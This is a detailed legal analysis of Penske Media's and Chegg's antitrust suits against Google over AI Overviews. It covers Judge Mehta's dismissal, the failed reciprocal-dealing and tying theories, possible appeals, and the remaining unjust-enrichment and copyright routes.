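Chegg, which sells homework help and other study tools to students, sued Google in February 2025. Chegg's shares lost a third of their value, according to *Online education company Chegg sues Google* (Morris, 2025). Penske Media sued on 12 September in a 101-page complaint. Penske owns more than 25 print and digital titles, employs nearly 800 people in publishing and has over 120 million visitors a month in the US.

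Penske could have sued for copyright infringement, but two rulings in June 2025 were discouraging. According to CJR, a federal judge found that Anthropic had not broken the law by training its Claude chatbot on copyrighted books, and a group of authors lost a case against Meta because the judge rejected their arguments. Penske instead used Chegg's lawyers and built on Chegg's antitrust theory. Google complained that Penske had copied Chegg's allegations "nearly verbatim", according to The Fashion Law's *Google Aims to Shut Down Penske Media Lawsuit Over AI Search*.

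Chegg rewrote its complaint after Google first asked the court to dismiss it, and Penske later did the same. PYMNTS's *Google Asks Judge to Reject Media Company Claims Over AI Search Overviews* (2026) reported that Google asked Mehta in January 2026 to dismiss Penske's suit, arguing that it had no legal basis. Both amended complaints therefore predate Mehta's March ruling against Helena and Emmerich, but they had already filled several of the gaps he would find in their suit.

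### What Penske and Chegg did differently

Unlike Helena and Emmerich, Penske Media Corporation defined a market in which Google was the dominant buyer of content. It defended that definition in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Amended Complaint* (2026), arguing that Google's search monopoly also makes it the dominant buyer of the pages that search engines index, and that Google had set the price of those pages at zero. Penske also described separate markets for three further uses of the same pages: republishing them, training models on them and grounding answers in them. Outsiders know little about prices in these markets because companies rarely disclose their licensing terms, as PPC Land (2026) notes. But Penske could point to AI companies without a search monopoly that had paid publishers tens of millions of dollars.

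The earlier plaintiffs had also called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which made it hard for them to claim a deal with Google. Penske said there was a deal that both sides had understood for years, and that Google had changed it.

The most important difference was that Penske and Chegg called their main claim reciprocal dealing, while Helena and Emmerich had called theirs tying. In a passage that Press Gazette quotes, Mehta replied that Helena and Emmerich were really describing "a sale of one product conditioned on the reciprocal supply of another", which is reciprocal dealing.

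### Reciprocal dealing

Suppose the only supermarket chain in a region will stock a soup maker's soup only if the soup maker buys its onions from the chain's own farm. Antitrust lawyers call this coercive reciprocal dealing. The soup maker may end up with worse or more expensive onions, and other growers lose a customer for reasons unrelated to their onions. In 1965, in a case against Consolidated Foods that Penske cited, the Supreme Court counted reciprocity among the anticompetitive practices that antitrust law targets.

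Penske took its definition of the offence from a 1990 appeals court decision, which the same court later vacated on other grounds. Under that definition, one party must have enough market power to make a second party treat it better than a free market would, and the second party must go along with the arrangement. Penske applied this to Google in four steps:

1. Google controls search referral traffic, and publishers can't get enough of it anywhere else.
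2. Google withholds that traffic from publishers that refuse to let it use their pages for AI.
3. Publishers give in, because disappearing from Google's results would be devastating.
4. Google therefore pays nothing for content that other AI companies pay for.

The first step was the easiest because Mehta had already found that Google had "no true competitor" in search. Penske also cited OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, who testified in the government's case that Google's leverage over websites came from the traffic it sends them. For the fourth step, Penske asked Mehta to imagine a market with several strong search engines. If one demanded free content for its AI products, a publisher could refuse to let it index the site and still get readers from the others. That search engine would then have to offer a better price or do without the content.

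Google argued that there was no arrangement. It said it had never promised to deliver traffic and could not make users click on links. It described its conduct as unilateral, citing cases from 1974 and 1986 in which one company had bought from another simply to "curry favor" or "maintain good relations". Buying from a customer in the hope of keeping its business is not a reciprocal deal, because the customer has committed to nothing. Google also called search traffic a free service.

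Penske replied that the courts in those cases had ruled after seeing all the evidence, whereas Mehta had to read its complaint in the way most favourable to Penske. It said that publishers gave Google their articles in exchange for traffic, and that Google's side of the bargain was to provide search distribution that "in fact induces user clicks", not to force anybody to click.

Mehta sided with Google. According to Bryant's report of the ruling, he wrote that the two companies had alleged only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic if they made their content available for free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote. "It is simply how a general search engine works."

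Penske called the arrangement an agreement throughout, but at this stage a judge has to accept only the plaintiff's facts, not the legal label the plaintiff puts on them. The facts here were that Google copies open web pages and links to them, that publishers earn money from the resulting visits, and that Google has spoken publicly about the benefits to both sides. Whether this amounts to an agreement is largely a legal question, so Mehta could answer it without a trial.

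He had answered much the same question in March, when he treated a Google manager's remark about "a balance" only as evidence of mutual benefit. Penske had somewhat better material. It said that Google itself recognised a "fundamental fair exchange" of crawling for links and told publishers that search traffic would reward high-quality content. Antitrust law doesn't require a signed contract, since courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave.

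Under Penske's version of the agreement, nobody can say what Google had agreed to do. A page that falls from the first result to the fifteenth loses nearly all its clicks, but hardly anyone would say that Google owed it first place. If expecting traffic were enough to create an agreement, every website that Google ranks would have one, on terms that neither side could state. Penske also quoted Microsoft's description of the old arrangement as an "implicit value exchange". That description supports Penske's history of the web better than the claim that Google had bound itself.

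Mehta's reasoning is less convincing about the second step of Penske's argument. Penske's main grievance was that Google would use a publisher's pages for AI answers unless the publisher gave up its normal place in search, rather than that Google had failed to deliver promised readers. Google did impose that condition, at least for grounding, until it began testing its opt-out switch in June 2026, and publishers complied. Under the 1990 definition, Google's power and the publishers' compliance might have been enough, whether or not Google had promised anything in return.

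As Singh describes the ruling, Mehta required an agreement between two parties to buy from one another, so the claim depended on whether Google had sold the publishers anything. Penske and Chegg said it had sold them traffic, which was harder to argue because traffic depends partly on what users click. Google does control the listings in its index, but a claim based on listings would have had a different problem, because Google's guides only describe what makes a page eligible.

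Penske had also argued that Mehta should treat coercive reciprocal dealing as illegal in itself, as courts have often treated tying, without weighing its good and bad effects on competition. Alternatively, it argued that the bad effects were clear, including prices below the competitive level and less choice for readers. The claim failed regardless of these arguments because Mehta had found no agreement.

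### Two versions of the tying claim

In a tying claim, as Singh explains, a court asks whether the seller makes access to one product conditional on taking another. The claim doesn't depend on whether two companies have agreed to exchange products, so it might seem to avoid the problem that defeated the first claim.

Penske and Chegg said that Google tied search traffic to the use of their content for AI training and grounding. According to Singh, Mehta answered that Google does not promise publishers any particular amount of traffic or make such an amount conditional on their content. Some publishers get a lot of traffic, some little and some none, for many reasons.

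That is true, but a company can set a condition on access without promising how much the access will be worth. For example, a market owner can rent stalls only to traders who buy insurance from the owner, even though nobody knows how many customers each trader will get. Mehta made the better objection to this version of the claim in March: Google takes AI training content from publishers rather than selling it to them.

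In the other version of its claim, Penske avoided this objection by alleging that Google tied AI Overviews to Search. On this theory, users have to take the second product because they can't get the ordinary results without the summaries. Mehta rejected this version because he saw Search and its AI features as one integrated product, a view he had set out in the earlier case.

### Monopoly claims in search and publishing

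Penske also accused Google of illegally maintaining its search monopoly. It argued that Google starts "miles ahead" of other AI companies because they have to pay for content that Google gets for free. If people are moving from lists of links to AI-written answers, cheaper content for those answers would also help Google stay dominant in search.

Google argued that AI Overviews are a product improvement and that it has no obligation to index publishers' pages on their preferred terms. For the second point, it relied on *Trinko*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision about the phone company Verizon. Under that decision, even a monopolist can usually choose whom it does business with.

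Penske answered that it was objecting to the conditions Google attached to an existing relationship. According to PPC Land's summary of the brief, Penske also made two other arguments. It said the rule about sharing advantages with rivals did not apply because Penske was a supplier to Google's search engine, not a direct rival. It also relied on an exception for a monopolist that deals voluntarily with another company for years and then changes the terms to its own benefit. The supplier argument is in some tension with Penske's claim that AI Overviews compete with its websites for readers. Both can be true if Penske is a supplier in one market and a competitor in another, but Penske can then apply each claim only to the market it concerns.

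Penske still had to show that it was the right company to bring a claim over harm to competition in search. It said it took part in that market as both a supplier of content and a buyer of traffic. It also cited *Blue Shield v. McCready*, a 1982 Supreme Court decision that let a patient sue over an alleged scheme against psychologists because harming patients like her was the means of carrying it out. On that reasoning, Penske argued, publishers could sue because taking their articles for free is how Google gets ahead of its AI rivals.

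Mehta dismissed this claim with the rest. The main obstacle was probably standing, as it had been for Helena, whose losses he had found to be outside the search market. His 2024 finding of an illegal monopoly could not solve this problem for Penske because it concerned the default deals that kept other search engines from reaching users. A publisher's complaint about not being paid for its articles is at most indirectly connected to those deals.

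The claims about publishing markets had a different weakness, because Mehta found their market definition too vague, according to *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下* (久遠, 2026) on the Japanese trade site Media Innovation. To prove attempted monopolisation, a plaintiff has to show anticompetitive conduct, an intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success in a properly defined market.

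Penske had called its market "online publishing". In antitrust law, a market consists of products that customers would accept in place of each other, and Penske's own titles show how hard that definition is to apply to online publishing. A parent comparing infant formulas on SheKnows will not switch to *Billboard*'s music charts if the article gets worse. A narrower market, such as entertainment trade news, would have been easier to define, but Penske would then have had to show that Google was close to monopolising that subject. Helena and Emmerich had at least tried to calculate Google's share of online news, though they counted every visit to YouTube.

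Penske separately claimed monopoly leveraging, which means using power in one market to gain an advantage in another. Courts now generally expect a plaintiff to show a danger of monopoly in the second market, so a vague definition of that market damages this claim too.

### The hearing and the ruling

In May 2026 Mehta denied the plaintiffs' request for oral argument as "unnecessary" but said he would schedule argument if he needed it (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*, 2026). He later held a hearing on Google's motion against Penske, and it seemed to go badly for Google.

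When Google's lawyers called AI Overviews a product improvement, Mehta reportedly said it "all seems really unfair". He said the improvement was built "on the backs of the publishers" and that such improvements "are not immune from antitrust scrutiny". He also said a market was forming for the content AI companies need. Search Engine Journal concluded that Penske's case might survive.

These quotations come from tweets by Jason Kint, who attended the hearing and runs Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers. Kint had an interest in the outcome and chose which remarks to pass on. The quotations may well be accurate, but a few lines from a hearing don't show how much time the judge spent on the weaknesses of Penske's case.

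Kint's tweets also quote, with scorn, the argument that won. Google's lawyers had called the exchange of crawling for traffic a "vague historical course of dealing". Mehta's holding in September was similar: publishers had good reason to expect traffic, but Google had not agreed to supply it.

Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers and other creators whose content Google reuses without paying, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*. But he wrote that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", and that antitrust law can't replace lawmakers' power to address economic harm from innovation. Abu-Fadel notes that Mehta did not say Congress should act.

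The sympathy and the dismissal are consistent because the Sherman Act does not prohibit unfairness. A dominant company does not necessarily violate it merely by paying its suppliers too little, and much of the publishers' objection is that Google pays them nothing. Penske and Chegg had to frame that objection as a restraint on competition, and each legal category they tried had an element that their allegations did not meet.

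### What the dismissal covers

Mehta dismissed the federal antitrust claims based on the allegations in the two complaints. There was no trial, and Google did not have to hand over internal documents about how it uses publishers' pages, which it might have had to do if the cases had continued. Mehta also did not decide whether AI Overviews had reduced Penske's or Chegg's traffic.

The judge dismissed the cases without prejudice, so the ruling itself does not bar either company from bringing its claims again. Google had asked for a dismissal with prejudice, arguing that Penske had known about the problems in Chegg's complaint and repeated them anyway, which showed that "they cannot be cured". Penske had asked for permission to amend if it lost, saying that new information about AI's effects kept appearing and that licensing markets were still developing. Helena's and Emmerich's claims, by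 contrast, had been dismissed with prejudice.

Mehta also did not decide the state-law claims for unjust enrichment, 久遠 reports. In these claims, the publishers argue, roughly, that Google should not keep what it gained at their expense. The Fashion Law explains that Google had argued Penske could not win this claim without showing fraud, coercion or a mistaken transfer. Penske's whole case was about coercion, so its failure to prove an antitrust agreement doesn't obviously settle the claim. Neither company had asked the court to decide whether Google infringed its copyright.

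Several news reports described the result more broadly. The description on Rao's article called it "another victory" for Google, which is fair as a count of cases but suggests a more final win than Google got. MobileSyrup's *Judge dismisses antitrust lawsuits over Google AI Overviews* (2026) said that the AI features "ultimately don't violate antitrust law", but Mehta didn't find that. A different plaintiff with a better-defined market, or evidence of a promise, could raise questions he has not answered, although his view that AI Overviews are part of Search would make some of those cases difficult.

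Campbell (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic*, came closer by saying that neither suit had made a "compelling case" that Google was leveraging its monopoly. But that standard is too high, because a complaint only has to be plausible at this stage. PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026) probably has the most accurate short summary, concluding that the theories advanced in these particular cases did not meet the requirements of existing antitrust law.

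Mehta expressed concern about publishers' finances, but he did not find as a fact that Google had harmed Penske or Chegg. A publisher could not use his ruling to prove its losses in another court. *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* (Montti, 2026) could mislead readers on this point, because its title suggests that he made a finding of harm.

### Criticism and defence of the ruling

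None of the parties immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, Abu-Fadel reports. Google's defence of the result is therefore mostly what its lawyers had already argued in court, which was that it had not promised publishers traffic, that they could leave the index, and that Penske wanted to stop the natural evolution of search.

The argument about leaving the index is the weakest of these for a company that depends on Google. Penske quoted the chief executive of People Inc., another large publisher, who said that Google used one crawler for both search and AI and that search traffic was still too important to give up. By the time of the hearing, Google had begun to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without leaving the index. But Search Engine Journal notes that a publisher that opts out also loses any visits from links in those features.

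Singh, one of the few antitrust specialists to have published a detailed response, accepts that courts can require plaintiffs to identify a precise theory, even in a fast-changing market. She criticizes the plaintiffs at least as much as she does Mehta. She would begin with Google's power as a buyer and separate its use of publishers' pages for search indexing from its use of the same pages for AI training and grounding. The tie would then be between those two uses, and the court would not need to find a promise of traffic.

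This describes Google's conduct more accurately than the claims that failed. It also matches how publishers think about their pages, since many welcome search crawlers and charge AI companies for a licence. But Penske had already alleged buying power and separate markets for AI content, and its case was still dismissed. A new plaintiff would still have to persuade a court that tying law covers a buyer's demands on its suppliers, which Mehta doubted in March, and that Google's use of free content harms competition as well as publishers.

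In Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*, Lim called the March ruling a setback but not a decisive defeat for Penske, because it was based on problems in how Helena and Emmerich had pleaded their case. Penske had already pleaded many of the same points more carefully by March, and it still lost in September. A better-drafted claim may yet survive, but after three failed complaints before the same judge, the remaining problems look harder to fix than Lim suggested.

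## Appeals, new complaints and state-law claims since the ruling

Penske and Chegg had 30 days from the entry of judgment to appeal. If the court entered judgment with the ruling on 30 September 2026, their deadline was 30 October. News outlets do not seem to have reported an appeal by either company by early December, but reporters can easily miss a notice of appeal because it is short, and only the court's docket would confirm whether one was filed. It is also unclear whether Helena and Emmerich appealed their March loss.

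### Missing the deadline

Federal courts enforce this deadline strictly. In 2007 the Supreme Court refused to excuse a late notice even though the trial judge had told the appellant the wrong date. The rules still allow a few ways to get more time. If a party asks the trial judge within 28 days to reconsider, it gets a new 30 days once the judge rules on the request. A party that missed the deadline can ask for an extension during the following 30 days if it can show good cause or excusable neglect. If the court never enters its judgment as a separate document, the 30 days start 150 days after the ruling.

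If Penske or Chegg missed the deadline to appeal, it could no longer challenge Mehta's ruling, but it could file a new complaint because he dismissed the claims without prejudice. Antitrust damages claims have a four-year limit, so those about the US launch of AI Overviews in May 2024 should stay open until about May 2028. A new suit in Washington would probably go back to Mehta, because that court's rules treat a refiled dispute between the same parties as related to the old one. A suit filed elsewhere would go to a different judge, though Google could ask to have it moved.

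A new complaint would also need new facts. When Penske Media Corporation asked in February for permission to amend if it lost, it cited the newer Ahrefs study of lost clicks and Microsoft's plans to help publishers earn money from AI uses of their content. These facts would strengthen its allegations about the harm and the value of its articles. But they would do little to show that Penske and Google had an agreement, and the lack of one defeated Penske's main claim. To show one, Penske would need something closer to a promise, such as a contract term or an internal document in which Google treated traffic as its side of a bargain. Plaintiffs usually get internal documents only after surviving a motion to dismiss, although some of Google's became public in the government's case.

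Helena and Emmerich have fewer options because Mehta dismissed their claims with prejudice. Their 30 days to appeal ended on a Sunday, so the deadline moved to Monday 20 April. Unless they appealed by then or won an extension, their case is over.

### What an appeals court might reverse

An appeal would go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court would review the dismissal without deferring to Mehta and would assume that the facts alleged in the complaints were true, which helps the publishers. But it could also uphold the dismissal for a reason Mehta didn't rely on, so the publishers would have to defeat Google's other arguments too, including its claim that it has no duty to index anyone's pages on their preferred terms.

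Mehta's view that Search and AI Overviews are one product looks like the easiest holding to attack, because it depends on what users want, which judges normally settle with evidence. In its brief, Penske quoted Mehta's own statement from the government's case that "search and GenAI are not completely interchangeable". It also cited the D.C. Circuit's 2001 *Microsoft* decision, under which two things can be separate products for tying purposes even if they complement each other. Penske's example of DuckDuckGo, which lets users turn its AI features off, only partly helps its case. It shows that some people want search without AI, but also that a rival treats AI answers as a feature of its search engine.

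Another federal judge has already let a similar claim proceed. Yelp, the business-review site, is suing Google in northern California over the local results Google puts on its search page. According to Penske's brief, the judge declined in October 2025 to dismiss Yelp's tying claim, partly because Google's terms of service could be read as barring users from removing those results. The judge also thought it plausible that some users read Google's content, went no further, and so were "coerced into consuming" it. The same reasoning would easily apply to an AI Overview at the top of the page.

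The D.C. Circuit doesn't have to follow that judge, and tying claims against Google have failed on appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Google Defeats Appeal of GPS Navigation Market Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the dismissal of a suit by businesses that put Google's maps on their websites and alleged that Google had forced them to buy its place-data tools too. Penske had argued that the trial judge's ruling in that case didn't apply to its own claims because those plaintiffs never identified which products they had been forced to buy.

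Penske argues in its brief that the tie between Search and AI Overviews harms competition in "online publishing", but Mehta found Penske's publishing market too vague. Even if the D.C. Circuit agreed that AI Overviews are a separate product, Penske would also have to get that finding reversed or propose a narrower market in a new complaint.

The no-agreement finding is harder to predict. Penske's best precedent may be a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court treated muffler dealers as parties to an unlawful combination from the day they unwillingly complied with their supplier's terms. Publishers could argue that they also complied unwillingly when they left their pages open to Googlebot. But the dealers had signed franchise contracts, and most publishers have no signed contract that obliges Google to send them readers. An appeals court could accept that the publishers were coerced and still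 agree with Mehta that Google had promised nothing in exchange.

The holding on standing in the search market is probably the least likely to be reversed. Penske's best answer is *McCready*, which let a patient sue after she was denied reimbursement because her therapist was a psychologist. But Penske would need to show that free articles help keep other search engines out, which involves a longer chain of events than the patient's loss of reimbursement.

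### The appeal in United States v. Google

The D.C. Circuit already has another of Mehta's Google cases, the government's search monopoly suit, and both sides have appealed.

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause in the lower court's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). In its 111-page opening brief, filed in May, Google argued that Mehta had punished it for outperforming its competitors and called his decision "as basic an error of antitrust law as a court can make" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling*, 2026). It made much the same argument in October, telling the court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

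The Justice Department and a group of states want tougher remedies. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that they filed notices of appeal on 3 February. Mehta had limited Google's contracts for search and AI apps, but he neither forced a sale of Chrome nor banned Google's default deals outright. Search Engine Land's *DOJ and states appeal Google search antitrust remedies ruling* identifies those default deals as the main point of dispute.

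According to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, though the court could choose a later date. A decision is therefore likely in 2027.

If the court upholds the monopoly finding, publishers can keep relying on it in their own cases against Google. Under the Clayton Act, private plaintiffs can use a final judgment in a government antitrust case as evidence against the same defendant. Courts can also stop the defendant from disputing facts it has litigated and lost. That would save a publisher from having to prove Google's power in search. But Penske and Chegg had the benefit of the same finding when they lost, and doubt about Google's power was not among Mehta's reasons for dismissing their cases.

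A reversal would hurt publishers more than an affirmance would help them, although how much it would hurt depends on the court's reason. If the court decided that Google's default deals were fair competition but did not reject the finding that Google has a monopoly, publishers could still use the trial evidence. Google could probably dispute the monopoly finding again, though, because it would no longer support a judgment against the company. If the court rejected Mehta's definition of the search market, for example because it left out chatbots, publishers would have to rebuild every theory that starts from Google's dominance.

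Publishers in New York are already relying on a different government victory, the Justice Department's win in its ad technology case against Google. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a certified class of website publishers asked a judge not to let Google pause a coming trial over its advertising technology. They argued that the government's win was strong and that Google's appeal would not disrupt their case. They can connect their claims to the government's case more easily than Penske could connect its claims to the search case, because they use the advertising tools at issue.

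Neither side's appeal would directly give publishers control over AI Overviews. Stronger remedies might eventually help by producing a second search engine worth bargaining with. If the D.C. Circuit sent the remedies back to Mehta, the government could ask him to reconsider an opt-out for publishers, which he refused in 2025 for lack of evidence. The government could now cite Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but he might reply that Google has since built its own opt-out.

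### The monopsony theory

Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist who was chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division in 2011–12, helped develop the most detailed theory for a new case. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, by Singh and Scott Morton, treats Google mainly as a buyer. Like Penske, they reason that a company that dominates search also dominates the buying of pages for a search index. Their theory requires that Google have monopsony power over those pages and that it gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct.

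They identify the exclusionary conduct as a tie between supplying pages for the search index and supplying the same pages for AI, a theory Singh also proposed after the September ruling. To show that the two are separate, they point to publishers that have licensed content for AI to companies such as OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral, and to the years in which Google used pages only for search. To show coercion, they argue that a buyer can force a seller to give something up, just as a seller can force a buyer to take it.

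Some of their evidence of coercion comes from the remedies trial in the government's case. Testimony there showed that Google used pages for AI Overviews even when the publisher had blocked AI training through Google-Extended. Google said the setting bound its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and that AI Overviews belonged to the search division. Internal documents indicated that honouring the opt-outs would have removed about 80 billion of 160 billion tokens (the word fragments from which a model learns). That figure doesn't support Singh and Scott Morton's conclusion that half of publishers had opted out, because it measures text, and a few very large sites could account for much of it.

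They also cite a Reuters Institute survey in which 79% of leading US news organisations had blocked OpenAI's crawlers but only 36% had used Google-Extended. They attribute the gap to fear of losing search traffic. That is plausible, but the Reuters Institute also suggested that publishers may have blocked OpenAI first because ChatGPT was better known or its crawler came out earlier.

The theory's main legal advantage is that a publisher wouldn't have to prove harm to readers. In *Telecor*, a 2002 case about pay phones in Oklahoma, an appeals court held that harm to suppliers was enough. Southwestern Bell controlled the pay-phone business there, which made it the dominant buyer of places to put pay phones, and it had signed long contracts with the owners of those places. The court rejected its argument that the plaintiff had to show harm to callers. This matters because users seem fairly content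 with AI Overviews. In one survey that Singh and Scott Morton cite, about 71% of people said Google Search was as good as before or better, and only 37% would turn the summaries off.

Google could respond by citing the Supreme Court's 2018 *American Express* decision, which weighed the effects on merchants and cardholders together because the card network served both at once. Singh and Scott Morton reply that search is less like a single transaction between two sides, particularly when the user reads the summary and never visits the publisher's site. Their distinction seems right, but Google could dispute it.

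Singh and Scott Morton wrote their article before either dismissal. Their theory could avoid the agreement problem that defeated reciprocal dealing, because Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers what a monopolist does alone. The theory would still face Mehta's objection from March that Google isn't selling publishers anything.

A publisher would have more difficulty showing that Google excludes competitors. Southwestern Bell's contracts kept competitors out of the places where they wanted to install phones, whereas Google's copying of an article doesn't stop OpenAI or Microsoft from buying a licence to it. To allege more than that Google pays too little, a publisher would have to show that free content gives Google such a large cost advantage that rivals can't compete, or that the loss of income is driving publishers out of business and leaving rivals with less content to buy.

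Google's opt-out switch weakens the theory for the future. A publisher that can keep its pages out of AI Overviews and stay in ordinary results will struggle to argue that Google still forces it to supply those pages for grounding. The switch doesn't eliminate claims for damages from May 2024 to June 2026, and it has less effect on claims about articles that Google has already used for training.

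### A claim built on Gemini

Mehta's remark that the Gemini chatbot might be a separate product has encouraged a different approach. In an October 2025 essay, *The Antitrust Case Against AI Overviews*, Singh had already argued that Google is using its search monopoly to take over the market for AI answer engines. Singh cites Gemini, ChatGPT and Perplexity as evidence that people want AI answers separately from a search engine.

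Singh compares Google's position with Microsoft's in the 1990s, when web browsers threatened to make Windows less important and Microsoft built its own browser into the operating system. The comparison is useful in the D.C. Circuit because that court ruled in 2001 that parts of the integration unlawfully maintained Microsoft's monopoly, but sent the tying claim back for a fuller analysis of its effects. A plaintiff might therefore do better by arguing that Google is protecting its search monopoly from chatbots than that it has tied two products together.

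Publishers are poorly placed to bring this claim. They can block Gemini through Google-Extended without any loss in search, so it is hard to argue that Google forces them to supply the chatbot. A publisher could argue that Google didn't respect the setting, but the trial testimony was about AI Overviews. If Google is unlawfully favouring its own AI answers, it is shutting out OpenAI, Perplexity and other chatbot makers, which could prove standing much more easily.

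They would still have to prove that users are forced to take the second product. Singh calls this requirement "trickier", since a user can scroll past an AI Overview or ignore the AI Mode button. Courts disagree about how much pressure is enough, and the essay argues that default settings and prominent placement can influence people almost as effectively as a rule would. On that view, AI Overviews are a better target than Gemini or AI Mode because they appear without being requested. But they are also the feature that Mehta has called part of Search.

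### Unjust enrichment in state court

Penske and Chegg also have unjust enrichment claims, which Mehta left undecided. In its brief, Penske relied on California law, which requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the plaintiff's expense. Penske said its articles had benefited Google through revenue from AI Overviews and a higher share price. For this claim, Penske wouldn't need to define an antitrust market or show that competition had suffered, but it would be seeking restitution of Google's gains rather than the triple damages available under antitrust law.

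California courts have not always accepted unjust enrichment as a separate claim. Penske argued that recent decisions do, and offered an alternative claim in quasi-contract, in which a court orders repayment as if there had been a contract. A judge had dismissed a similar claim against OpenAI in *Tremblay*, a 2024 case brought by authors, because they had not alleged that OpenAI got the benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or request. Penske answered that Google had coerced it by threatening its search traffic. A state judge could accept that without finding an agreement, since people can be coerced into giving something up without getting anything in return.

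The time limit is less urgent than the deadline for appeal. When a federal court dismisses a state-law claim heard alongside federal ones, a federal statute pauses the state time limit while the claim is pending and for 30 days after its dismissal. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that the plaintiff then gets whatever time it had left. Limits for unjust enrichment vary, but two or three years is common. If a two-year limit began with the US launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, Penske had used about 16 months when it sued in September 2025 and would have until roughly the end of June 2027. Chegg sued earlier and would have until about January 2028.

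Copyright law is a more serious obstacle. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that protect the same kind of work and enforce rights equivalent to copyright, such as the right to stop copying. A state-law claim survives if it requires something extra that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher claimed that OpenAI had enriched itself by training models on Ziff Davis's articles. Judge Sidney Stein ruled in December 2025 that the Act displaced this claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Wins Partial Dismissal of Ziff Davis’ Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

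Penske can argue that its case has the extra element Ziff Davis's lacked, because OpenAI had no search traffic to withhold. That difference is real but may not be enough, because Penske itself describes the benefit to Google as taking its articles for republishing, training and grounding without paying, which is very close to an allegation of copying. Google could also try to move the case to federal court by arguing that the claim is really a copyright claim.

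Displacement can leave a publisher with no claim. Many courts hold that the Copyright Act displaces state-law claims over the facts in an article, even though copyright doesn't protect those facts. So if an AI Overview restates a publisher's reporting in new words, the publisher's copyright claim might fail because Google took only facts, and its unjust enrichment claim might fail because the facts came from a copyrightable work.

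One narrow exception is "hot news" misappropriation, which dates from a 1918 Supreme Court decision that stopped a news agency from copying the Associated Press's fresh reports. A few states, including New York, still recognise it. In 1997 a federal appeals court in New York limited it to time-sensitive information that was costly to gather, where a direct competitor's free-riding would threaten the incentive to gather it. In 2011 the same court rejected a hot-news claim by investment banks against a website that reported their stock recommendations.

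The exception would not help Chegg, whose study materials don't lose their value in a day. It fits some of Penske's titles better, because *Deadline* and *Variety* compete to break entertainment news that may be worth little by the next morning. But Penske would have to show that AI Overviews repeat those stories while they are still new, and Google has mostly kept the summaries away from breaking news.

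## Copyright claims in US courts

Because Mehta did not rule on copyright, publishers can still sue Google for infringement. A plaintiff must own a registered copyright and prove that Google copied its protected expression, but it doesn't have to define a market or show that Google promised it traffic. Google can then defend itself, usually by proving fair use.

An article like the SheKnows guide to infant formula could support separate claims over training, grounding and display. A judge could find the training lawful and the summary unlawful, or the reverse. Most US rulings so far concern training, but grounding and display keep readers on Google's page.

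### Search engines before AI

Search engines won most of the older cases. In 2003 and 2007 the Ninth Circuit let them show thumbnail copies of photographs, because the thumbnails helped people find pictures and were too small to replace the originals. Judges call a use with a new purpose like this transformative, which counts heavily in favor of fair use under the first factor.

In 2006 a federal court in Nevada ruled on Google's "cached" links, which opened Google's stored copy of a web page. Blake Field, a lawyer, had posted 51 of his works online and sued Google for caching them. He knew a "no-archive" tag would have prevented this and deliberately left it out. The court ruled that the caching was fair use and that Field had implicitly permitted it.

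The 2015 Google Books decision is Google's most useful precedent. Google had scanned millions of whole books to make them searchable, and it showed users snippets about an eighth of a page long. The federal appeals court in New York held that this was fair use. It accepted that a snippet could sometimes replace a book, for example for a student who only needed the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, but reasoned that the student would be taking a historical fact, which the author doesn't own.

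Publishers can also use the same decision to argue against AI Overviews, which are often meant to give readers all they want. Google had turned snippets off for dictionaries and cookbooks, where a single snippet might have done the same, and the court counted this in its favour.

Meltwater, a news search service, lost a copyright case to the Associated Press in 2013. It had copied AP stories from the web and sent excerpts to paying clients, who rarely clicked through to the originals. A Manhattan judge rejected its fair use defence because the excerpts substituted for the news. But the excerpts were verbatim and sometimes covered more than half of a story, so the case doesn't settle what happens when a model rewrites the text.

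In 2023 the Supreme Court made fair use harder to prove. The case concerned Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that a new style or meaning isn't enough when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. The copier then needs a particular reason for using that work.

### The 2025 training rulings

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, released a pre-publication report on AI training. It concluded that training is sometimes fair use, depending on what the model is for, where the works came from and how the outputs affect the market. The Office was more sceptical about grounding, where a system retrieves material to help it answer a query. It thought that using news articles this way to produce summaries or shortened versions was less likely to be transformative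 than providing links. AI Overviews work much like this, but courts don't have to follow the Office, and the Trump administration dismissed its head the day after the report came out.

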